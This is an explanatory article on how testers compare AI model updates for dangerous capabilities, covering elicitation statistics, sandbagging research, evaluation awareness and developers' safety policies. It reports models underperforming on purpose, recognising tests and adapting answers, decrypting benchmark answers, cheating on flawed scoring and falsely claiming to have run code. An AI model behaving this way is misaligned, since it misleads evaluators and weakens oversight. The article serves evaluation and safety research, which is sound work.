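The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has claimed that its model can't do a certain kind of harmful task well enough to matter, and has set the capability threshold at 50% of 100 held-out tasks. It then updates the model. The testers run both versions with ordinary prompts, the recipe they tuned on the old version, and a new recipe they tuned on the new version's development tasks. The table shows the number of tasks solved, with 95% intervals in brackets.

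| | Default | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12 (7–20) | 31 (23–41) | 36 (27–46) |
| New version | 12 (7–20) | 30 (22–40) | 44 (35–54) |

The default comparison and the rerun of the old recipe (30 against 31) both show no change. An evaluator who stopped there would report that the update had not changed the model's capability.

The new recipe adds 5 points to the old version's score and 14 to the new one's. Statisticians call the difference between these gains an interaction. Here it is

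(44 − 30) − (36 − 31) = 9 points.

If the interaction were zero, the new recipe would have helped both versions equally, and the testers could attribute the whole gain to their own progress. A positive interaction suggests that the new version has capabilities the old recipe failed to bring out, or that the new recipe works better on the version the testers tuned it on.

The intervals show how far luck could have affected each score. They use a formula called the Wilson interval. For a success rate p on n tasks, its ends are

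[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.44 and n = 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 34.7% to 53.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval over the simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), for small sets of tasks. In its simulations with 100 tasks, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The textbook formula is especially misleading for inability claims. If a model solves none of 100 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%.

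### The inability claim loses its support

The old version scored 31%, with an interval that ended at about 41%, well below the threshold. The new version scored 44%, with an interval that reaches about 54%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. By that method, the chance that the true rate is above 50% is less than one in 10,000 for the old version with the old recipe, and about one in nine for the new version with the new recipe.

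The real position is worse than one in nine, because these calculations cover only luck with a particular recipe and leave out the elicitation gap. One round of tuning took the new version from 30% to 44%, and another 6 points would bring it to the 50% threshold. The developer no longer has good evidence that the new version can't do the harmful task half the time, though the test hasn't shown that it can.

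The old version's score also rose from 31% to 36%, although its weights had not changed. The rise may be chance, but it could also occur because the testers got better at elicitation. Because better elicitation can raise scores, Redwood Research advises developers to rerun evaluations periodically as scaffolds and post-training methods advance.

### Has the update added capability?

The evidence that the update caused the 8-point rise, from 36 to 44, is weaker than the evidence against the inability claim. Testing for a gain properly requires the results for each task.

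Suppose that with the new recipe both versions solved the same 30 tasks and both failed 50. The new version alone solved 14, and the old version alone solved 6. The 80 tasks on which they agreed don't help to decide which is better. The exact form of McNemar's test looks only at the 20 on which they differed. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like the toss of a fair coin, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

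p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20. Equally good versions would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, so the result falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty.

Comparing the two intervals by eye, which Arawjo describes as common practice, would not have settled the question. The intervals for 36% and 44% overlap widely, but they would be the same if the new version had solved every task the old one did and eight more. That 8-to-0 split would have a p-value of about 0.008, strong evidence of a difference.

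The result does not show that the versions are equal either. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own tests, none of which found a significant difference. An approximate 95% interval for the gain in the example runs from −1 to +17 points. By the formula used in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the testers would need about 240 held-out tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points if the versions disagreed on 20% of tasks. That paper includes a pair of models that disagreed on 241 questions, split 121 to 120. By the same formula, telling them apart would take about 2.4 million questions.

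The interaction of 9 points is even less certain because it combines four scores. Its exact uncertainty depends on each task's result in all four runs. If each recipe gain had a standard error of 4.5 points and the errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 4.5 × √2, or about 6.4 points. The 9 points would then be about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

The testers should also decide in advance which comparison they will rely on. The table's three columns give them three chances to find a difference between the versions, and the more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. In one of the four comparisons in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, six tasks improved and none got worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 on its own. The result was no longer significant after a correction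 for the four tests.

The developer can consistently drop the inability claim even though the difference between versions might be chance. The claim is that the new version falls short of 50%, which the developer has to support with evidence whether or not the versions differ. If both versions had scored 44%, the update would appear to have added nothing, but the developer would have lost its evidence that either version falls short of 50%.

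### Why the difference in scores does not bound the difference in capability

More tasks would narrow the intervals around 36% and 44%, but the 8-point difference would still not measure how much capability the update added. Even if the true success rates with the new recipe were exactly 36% and 44%, they would only be lower bounds on capability, so C(old) ≥ 36% and C(new) ≥ 44%. The difference C(new) − C(old) could be anything from −56 points, if the old version could reach 100% and the new one is already at its best, to +64 points, if the reverse is true.

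To show that capability has risen by at least some amount, testers need a lower bound on the new version and an upper bound on the old one. If they had a convincing argument that no recipe within the budget could get the old version above 40%, the new version's 44% would show a gain of at least 4 points. To show that capability has not risen, they need an upper bound on the new version, as they do for the inability claim. In both cases, the argument depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for better recipes.

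### Equal effort and best effort

A developer who wants to know what the update did should put equal effort into eliciting both versions, by tuning a recipe for each one separately with the same techniques, staff time and token budget. Using the same recipe on both would not be enough, because each recipe in the example was tuned on one version and had an advantage on it. If tuning with today's techniques took the old version to 41%, the apparent gain would shrink from 8 points to 3.

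A claim that the new version lacks a capability requires the best elicitation effort the budget allows on that version, regardless of the effort spent on the old one. Raising the old version's score to 41% would not change the new version's 44% or reduce the doubt about whether the new version falls below the threshold. If the old version stays in use, the developer's claim about it requires the same effort.

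The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that compare a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough to release. It advises testers to apply techniques such as worked examples consistently to both models, vary the prompts, and check whether low scores come from refusals or sandbagging. In the example, consistency without these checks would be misleading. The old recipe gives 31% and 30%, so the new version looks no more capable than the old, but that recipe misses at least 14 points that the new version could score.

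Unequal effort can be acceptable if it works against the conclusion the testers want to draw. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, and said they were therefore underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities. Because this makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison than it is, it strengthens their conclusion that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get from open models. The same data could not support a claim that gpt-oss was the most capable of the models compared.

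Their other comparison was with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High capability. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on nearly every test, which supports judging gpt-oss to be below High too. This argument depends on the earlier judgement about o3, which in turn depends on how well OpenAI had elicited o3's capabilities at the time.

A team that can't do every run should test the new version first, because the decision to release it depends on what others could make it do. Once the new recipe exists, running it on the old version takes little extra work. Tuning a separate recipe for the old version takes much more, and matters mainly to a developer who wants to learn what its training achieved.

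## What if the new version holds back or recognises the test?

A version can score badly because the testers' elicitation method is poor, or because the model performs below its ability, which is called sandbagging. In an ordinary failure, the model lacks the ability. Sandbagging is also harder to spot than refusal because a sandbagged answer looks like an honest mistake. Sandbagging that a model chose for itself would be harder to study than the kind researchers create, because nobody would know the model's true ability in advance.

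Evaluation awareness is separate from holding back. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, and a model instructed to fail will do so even if it doesn't recognise the test. The two are connected when a model does worse because it has noticed the test.

A comparison of versions can be distorted if one version holds back more than the other, or is more likely to recognise the test. Suppose the old version can solve 40 of 100 tasks and does so, while the new version can solve 55 but holds back on 15. Both score 40, so the update seems to have added nothing. If the next version can also solve 55 but doesn't hold back, the score rises by 15 points with no change in capability.

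Recognising a test can also raise a score. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A later version that did this more often would look better at research than it was.

### Models with a known hidden ability

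To find out how well a technique recovers a withheld ability, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Password-locked models, which hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, provide this. The score with the password shows the true ability, so researchers can calculate what share of the hidden part a technique brings back without using the password:

recovery = (score with the technique − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

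If a model scores 85% with the password and 5% without it, a technique that raises the locked score to 65% recovers 60 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 75%. Random variation can make this figure slightly higher than 100%.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, introduced this method, using models that are now far behind the best. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden ability. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, even some locked with a different password. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked if the researchers could score answers. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people demonstrating.

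In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared more techniques in *The Elicitation Game*. One was activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without changing its weights. Steering failed even on the multiple-choice questions, where prompting had worked. The researchers recommended fine-tuning where possible, but some outside testers have no way to do it.

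### Steering that matches fine-tuning

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, showed that steering can work on many locked models if researchers do it differently. They recorded a model's activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password. The average difference gave them a direction, v, along which the locked and unlocked states differ. They then changed the activations h at a few selected layers of the locked model:

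h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

The first step removes the model's current value along v, and the second inserts t\*, the typical value when the password is present. The change is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers to individual questions.

Earlier steering methods added a fixed amount in some direction, which can fall short because these locks behave like switches. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the locked state was at −28 along the direction v and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero covers only 29% of that distance (28/96), and it recovered about a quarter to a third of the hidden ability.

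Across 11 locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, the new method's average recovery was 94–101% on multiple-choice science questions, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. Adding random noise to a model, a technique from 2024, recovered at most 3%. In the two models tested with fewer examples, two of each kind were enough for 97% recovery. A direction learned from school science questions recovered about 90% of hidden knowledge on tests about hazardous biology and hacking, so testers may not need dangerous examples to look for a dangerous ability.

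The results were less consistent elsewhere. The method recovered 94% and 99% on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' own locked models, but 44% on a third. On programming tasks, it recovered 92–105% in three models specialised in code and 39% in a general one, whose ability to program with the password also got worse.

The method failed on the more resistant kind of lock from *The Elicitation Game*. When Le and colleagues built their own version of this lock, neither steering nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19%. On the original model, steering seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but much of the model's text was incoherent. When they counted only coherent answers, recovery was 35%. Testers who score only the answer letter can therefore overestimate how much usable ability they have recovered.

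### Attention heads and partial fine-tuning

Two studies from November 2026 used larger models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* examined four open models with 20 to 70 billion weights. The researchers gave each model 400 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They grouped each model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in a text to another, by which heads' outputs varied together.

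When the models failed on purpose, their attention heads had fewer strong links with others in their group. This held for all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming groups. The differences were small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest instructions never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number at random, and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. The gain varied by model.

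These models failed because of a prompt, and a tester who knew that could delete it. The result is more useful as evidence that deliberate failure leaves a measurable trace inside models of this size. But the researchers found the trace by comparing the same model in honest and sandbagging conditions, and a tester who does not know whether a model is holding back has no honest condition to compare with.

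Enough fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so its behaviour afterwards does not show what it was already inclined to do. To address this, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained only 3–25% of the weights that fine-tuning would normally adjust, then compared the result with full fine-tuning. A model that already has a hidden behaviour should pick it up more fully from this limited training than a control model does.

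Researchers first built five models with 8 billion weights, each with a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only under particular instructions. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from controls without the habits, but training 5% of the weights on plain examples of the habit could. This training also distinguished seven models with 14 billion weights, built by other researchers, from the original model they came from.

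Two open models that nobody had deliberately altered are the most relevant cases for judging ordinary models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, a behaviour that earlier researchers had found only through a very large search for prompts. After training on 5% of the available weights, the model showed 64% as much of this behaviour as after full training. The figure was 0% for two behaviours that the search had never triggered, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. In Gemma3-27b-it, the method detected a tendency to express distress that normally appears only after several turns of conversation.

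Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that the models could always produce, such as lying about code, and did not test withheld skills. They also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. If the method does extend to skills, the old version would be a natural control when comparing two versions. If the new version learned a dangerous task from much less training than the old one, it was probably closer to having the ability beforehand. Testers would also need to train both versions on unrelated tasks to check that the new one does not simply learn everything faster.

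### How often do current models recognise tests?

Recognition has become more common as models have improved. OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that o3 and later models came to reason more about their situation, such as whether a task was a test, during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Safety training can have the same effect. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalled that an earlier model had raised the possibility of a test in perhaps 1–2% of cases. In later work with OpenAI on o3, some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. An update intended to make a model more skilful or safer can therefore also change how it responds to tests.

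Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). In December 2026, OpenAI stated that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Alongside fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report in The Decoder.

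Evaluators often measure test awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. This count is imperfect because a model could recognise a test without writing it down, and a change in wording can alter the count. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such mentions than Claude Opus 4.6 in one audit, but that Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them.

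### Does recognising a test change the result?

The best evidence on this question concerns safety behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models at OpenAI, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

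The forum writer peralice (2026) found a different pattern in a small experiment on two versions of one model, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment placed Anthropic's models in a test that offered an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Runs with cheating | Ordinary prompt | Prompt mentions the benchmark |
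|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the sentence, the update seems to have cut cheating by 23 points. With it, the cut is 46 points, because the sentence has a strong effect on the new version and barely any on the old one. The sentence also hints at what the test measures, which may be why it had an effect and Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not.

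On a wider set of tests designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third the rate of the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it cheated, and peralice judged that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. These tests took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They still show how an update can look like a large improvement in honesty when part of the change is in how the model behaves on tests it can recognise.

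There is much less evidence that recognition lowers scores on capability tests. Hsu and Arnesen's models seem to have misread what the tests required rather than hidden an ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* cites 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed without being explicitly told to, but the scenarios were constructed and the models are now old. Models' rising awareness of being tested is a good reason to check for sandbagging, but it does not show that sandbagging is common.

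### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic addressed the problem in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The models concerned are Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2.

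*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the Risk Report, identifies the most important step in the report's argument as the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." Anthropic defines these as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and manage the model's behaviour. Several later steps depend on this claim. If a model could not hide serious misalignment, then finding none through monitoring is good evidence that there is none.

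A clean audit is stronger evidence when the audit is more likely to catch a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If their audit would catch such a problem 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1%. If the audit would catch it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. So when an update makes a model better at recognising or evading checks, the same clean audit is weaker evidence for the new version than for the old one.

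The claim about covert capabilities is also an inability claim, but a low score is especially hard to interpret here because the test measures the ability to mislead evaluators. Anthropic also has evidence from models it deliberately trained to be broadly misaligned. It found their behaviour easy to detect, although it became less confident in this argument after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also believes that its alignment tests are robust to evaluation awareness. In the Risk Report, Anthropic is more cautious about sandbagging. It accepts that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, but argues that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might still catch it.

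The outside explanation calls many of the report's arguments "hand-wavy", which seems fair for the steps that infer safety from a lack of observed problems. The reasoning also predates Fable 5.2, whose response to test cues changed sharply in peralice's experiment.

### Would these techniques work on a model that chose to hold back?

There is reason to expect fine-tuning to work, because training on good demonstrations changes the weights wherever the model's output falls short of them, whatever the cause. Le and colleagues also tested models closer to the worrying case. They used reinforcement learning, without a password, to train a model to answer wrongly whenever a prompt suggested an evaluation, and varied the wording so that it had to respond to the general idea of being evaluated. One model scored 85% normally and 4% when the prompt suggested a test. Steering recovered 95–101% of the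 difference in three model families.

But these models have between 1.5 and 4 billion weights, and the success was on multiple-choice questions. When models were trained to hold back while writing free text, steering failed in three of the four usable runs. Most real tasks of concern, such as planning an attack over many steps, are closer to free writing than to multiple choice.

The steering method also needs examples of the model behaving honestly. In an experiment, a password or a change of prompt supplies these, but testers of an ordinary model may have none. Without using the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the hidden hazardous knowledge. When they took a direction learned from a model prompted to fail and applied it to a model with a trained lock, they recovered about 0%. If two artificial causes of sandbagging differ this much inside the model, a direction learned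 from either may not work on a model that sandbags without being deliberately made to. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method works on natural sandbagging.

Fine-tuning has a weaker version of the same problem. It needs demonstrations of success, and as models overtake human experts in some fields, testers may have nobody who can write them. Reinforcement learning avoids this by using the model's own attempts, but a tester who suspects sandbagging has reason to distrust those attempts.

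Testers can't take a recovery rate from locked models, which are trained to hide an ability, and apply it to a new version. If steering recovers 94% of a planted ability, that doesn't show that a 30% score on a dangerous task is within a few points of the new version's limit. A successful recovery on the new version is much more informative. If fine-tuning or steering raises its score on held-out tasks, the higher score is a new lower bound on its capability, and testers don't need to know why the first score was low.

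Locked models are still useful for checking a recipe after an update. Testers with fine-tuning access can lock a harmless skill behind a password in a copy of each version, then give the copies to colleagues who don't know the password. If the colleagues recover the skill in the old version but not in the new one, their recipe probably works less well on the new version, and a low score for that version on dangerous tasks deserves less trust.

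A simpler check needs only ordinary access. Testers can run the same capability tasks on both versions with and without obvious signs of a test, such as artificial file names or tools that return implausible data. If the new version solves 44 tasks in the realistic setting and 30 in the obvious test, while the old version solves about 35 in both, the obvious test would wrongly show a decline. Equal scores in the two settings would be less conclusive, because the new version might recognise both as tests.

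## Which updates make developers repeat elicitation?

Eliciting the best performance from two versions takes weeks, and developers now release updates faster than that. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published safety documents for new or updated models four times in eight weeks. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on two smaller models to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. OpenAI then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

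Developers therefore need a rule for deciding which updates to test thoroughly. Most such rules have a trigger, such as a rise in an automated score or the passing of a set number of months.

### Anthropic's trigger since 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company publishes every version, so readers can see how the trigger for repeating elicitation has changed.

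| Version | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A released model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, plus a Risk Report every three to six months |

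Effective compute works like the compute-equivalent gain described earlier, so a fourfold rise means an improvement worth four times the training compute.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky subjects showed a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It then needed a comprehensive assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order one. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

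For the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. It had to test models without safety training, because attackers might get past refusals or steal the weights, and to consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If the company could not make its case, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

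Anthropic used calendar time as a proxy for improvements in elicitation because it had no metric for them, and it planned to track effective compute during pretraining. An update whose gains all came from post-training could therefore have gone up to six months without a comprehensive assessment, unless the automated tests detected the gains or the officer intervened. This was a serious gap because post-training can add a lot of capability.

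### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In 2024, for example, one round of tests finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation. The company extended the interval between tests to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

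In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such omissions. It also admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the first policy required.

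Anthropic may have been right that the risk was low for those models, but this is hard for outsiders to check. Step-by-step prompting alone made a large difference to GPT-4 in March 2023.

The omissions also only partly support a longer interval. A tester can add "think step by step" to a prompt in seconds, and best-of-N takes more computing than staff time. A checklist would have prevented both omissions. Extra time matters more for the slower work that version 2.2 also called for, such as building scaffolds and fine-tuning.

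### The 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Later that month it replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

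Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still appears to be the current version. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. It does not have to publish one with each release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis in two situations:

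- It releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed. It then has 30 days.

The new rules omit the fourfold figure and give no other number to define "significantly". Anthropic must report capability evaluations for every model in a Risk Report, though it can analyse similar models together. The new rules also omit version 2.2's detailed elicitation requirements and its rule that the company must treat a threshold as passed when it cannot show otherwise. But they apply to internal models between releases, and they require outside review when a heavily redacted report covers models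 past the threshold for automated research.

That threshold shows how far the policy has moved from testing one version at a time. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress or expects this to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 that declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says Anthropic does not think that model meets it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the filing relies on the company's forecast, while the system card assesses a single model.

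METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. METR had access to extensive non-public data, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review.

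Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive announced further voluntary measures, including an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The wait could give testers some time with a model before it begins to speed up development of the next one, but it does not determine which updates they must test.

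### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

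The Code of Practice is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. A company can use it to show that it meets the Act's legal duties, so a signatory that skips a step may have to show compliance another way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number or kind of users, the computing power a model uses to answer, or new abilities to act, such as access to tools. The results, together with monitoring and incident reports, help determine whether a signatory broadens its assessment or carries out a full one.

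The light tests do not have to meet the standard in Appendix 3 of the chapter. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risks of under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. Its examples include changing the test-time computing power, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. Testers must match both the abilities of misuse actors and the conditions in which they expect people to use the model.

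Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power when the model runs can all do this if they materially change the model's capabilities. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment before putting the change on the market, though it can reuse parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

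Better evaluation methods can also require an update, even if nobody has changed the model. This provision covers cases where testers raise the best known score of a fixed version. Anthropic's version 3.4 has no explicit trigger for such cases.

Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable. A similarly safe or safer model can also do without independent outside evaluators. To qualify, it must satisfy three conditions:

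- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The condition on benchmarks depends heavily on what counts as negligible. If two models are equally capable and a signatory runs ten independent benchmarks, each equally likely to favour either model, the chance that the new model scores no higher on any of them is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). A strict reading would therefore disqualify almost every equally capable model, while a generous margin could let through a real improvement. Signatories have to run these benchmarks under the Code's ordinary rules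 for model evaluations, so the elicitation exemption does not cover them. The Code is therefore stricter about a test that excuses a model from further work than about a test that decides when such work begins, although a weak result can have the same effect in both cases.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 revision sets no compute multiple. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as access to fine-tuning, and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly significant gains in capability. Automated "scalable evaluations" give a first indication of whether a model has passed a threshold, and "deep dives", such as tests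 with human experts, can supply further evidence. The tests are meant to approximate what a relevant adversary could get from the model, so they use the highest-capability settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In 2024 it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally, then reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Its early-warning evaluations have alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches a critical level of capability.

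All three companies have thus replaced a numerical threshold with a judgement. The numbers were hard to use, since Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question. But an outsider could at least ask whether a model had passed a fourfold rise in effective compute, and it is much harder to show that a company was wrong to call a gain insignificant or expected. OpenAI's rule on incremental updates also requires some testing first, because the company must know how much capability an update has added before it can tell whether the framework covers that update.

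### What developers tested again for two 2026 releases

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran new tests in the main areas of dangerous capability. In biology and chemistry, it concluded that the model could help with known weapons but not novel ones. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had led Anthropic to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

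Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research, and outside tests supported its conclusion that the model was far from replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every hacking test the company reported. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 on a simulated influence campaign, where it did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

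Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 as well as with its direct predecessor, Opus 5, was sensible. A comparison with Opus 5 alone could have made the new model look like a large advance without showing how close it was to Anthropic's strongest earlier results. The claim about novel weapons still depends on elicitation. If a better elicitation method could overcome the weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, it might also overcome those in Opus 5.5.

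Anthropic kept the overall assessment of low misalignment risk from the August Risk Report, whose coverage ended ten weeks before the release of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also reused the expanded biological safeguards from Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the policy behind the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.

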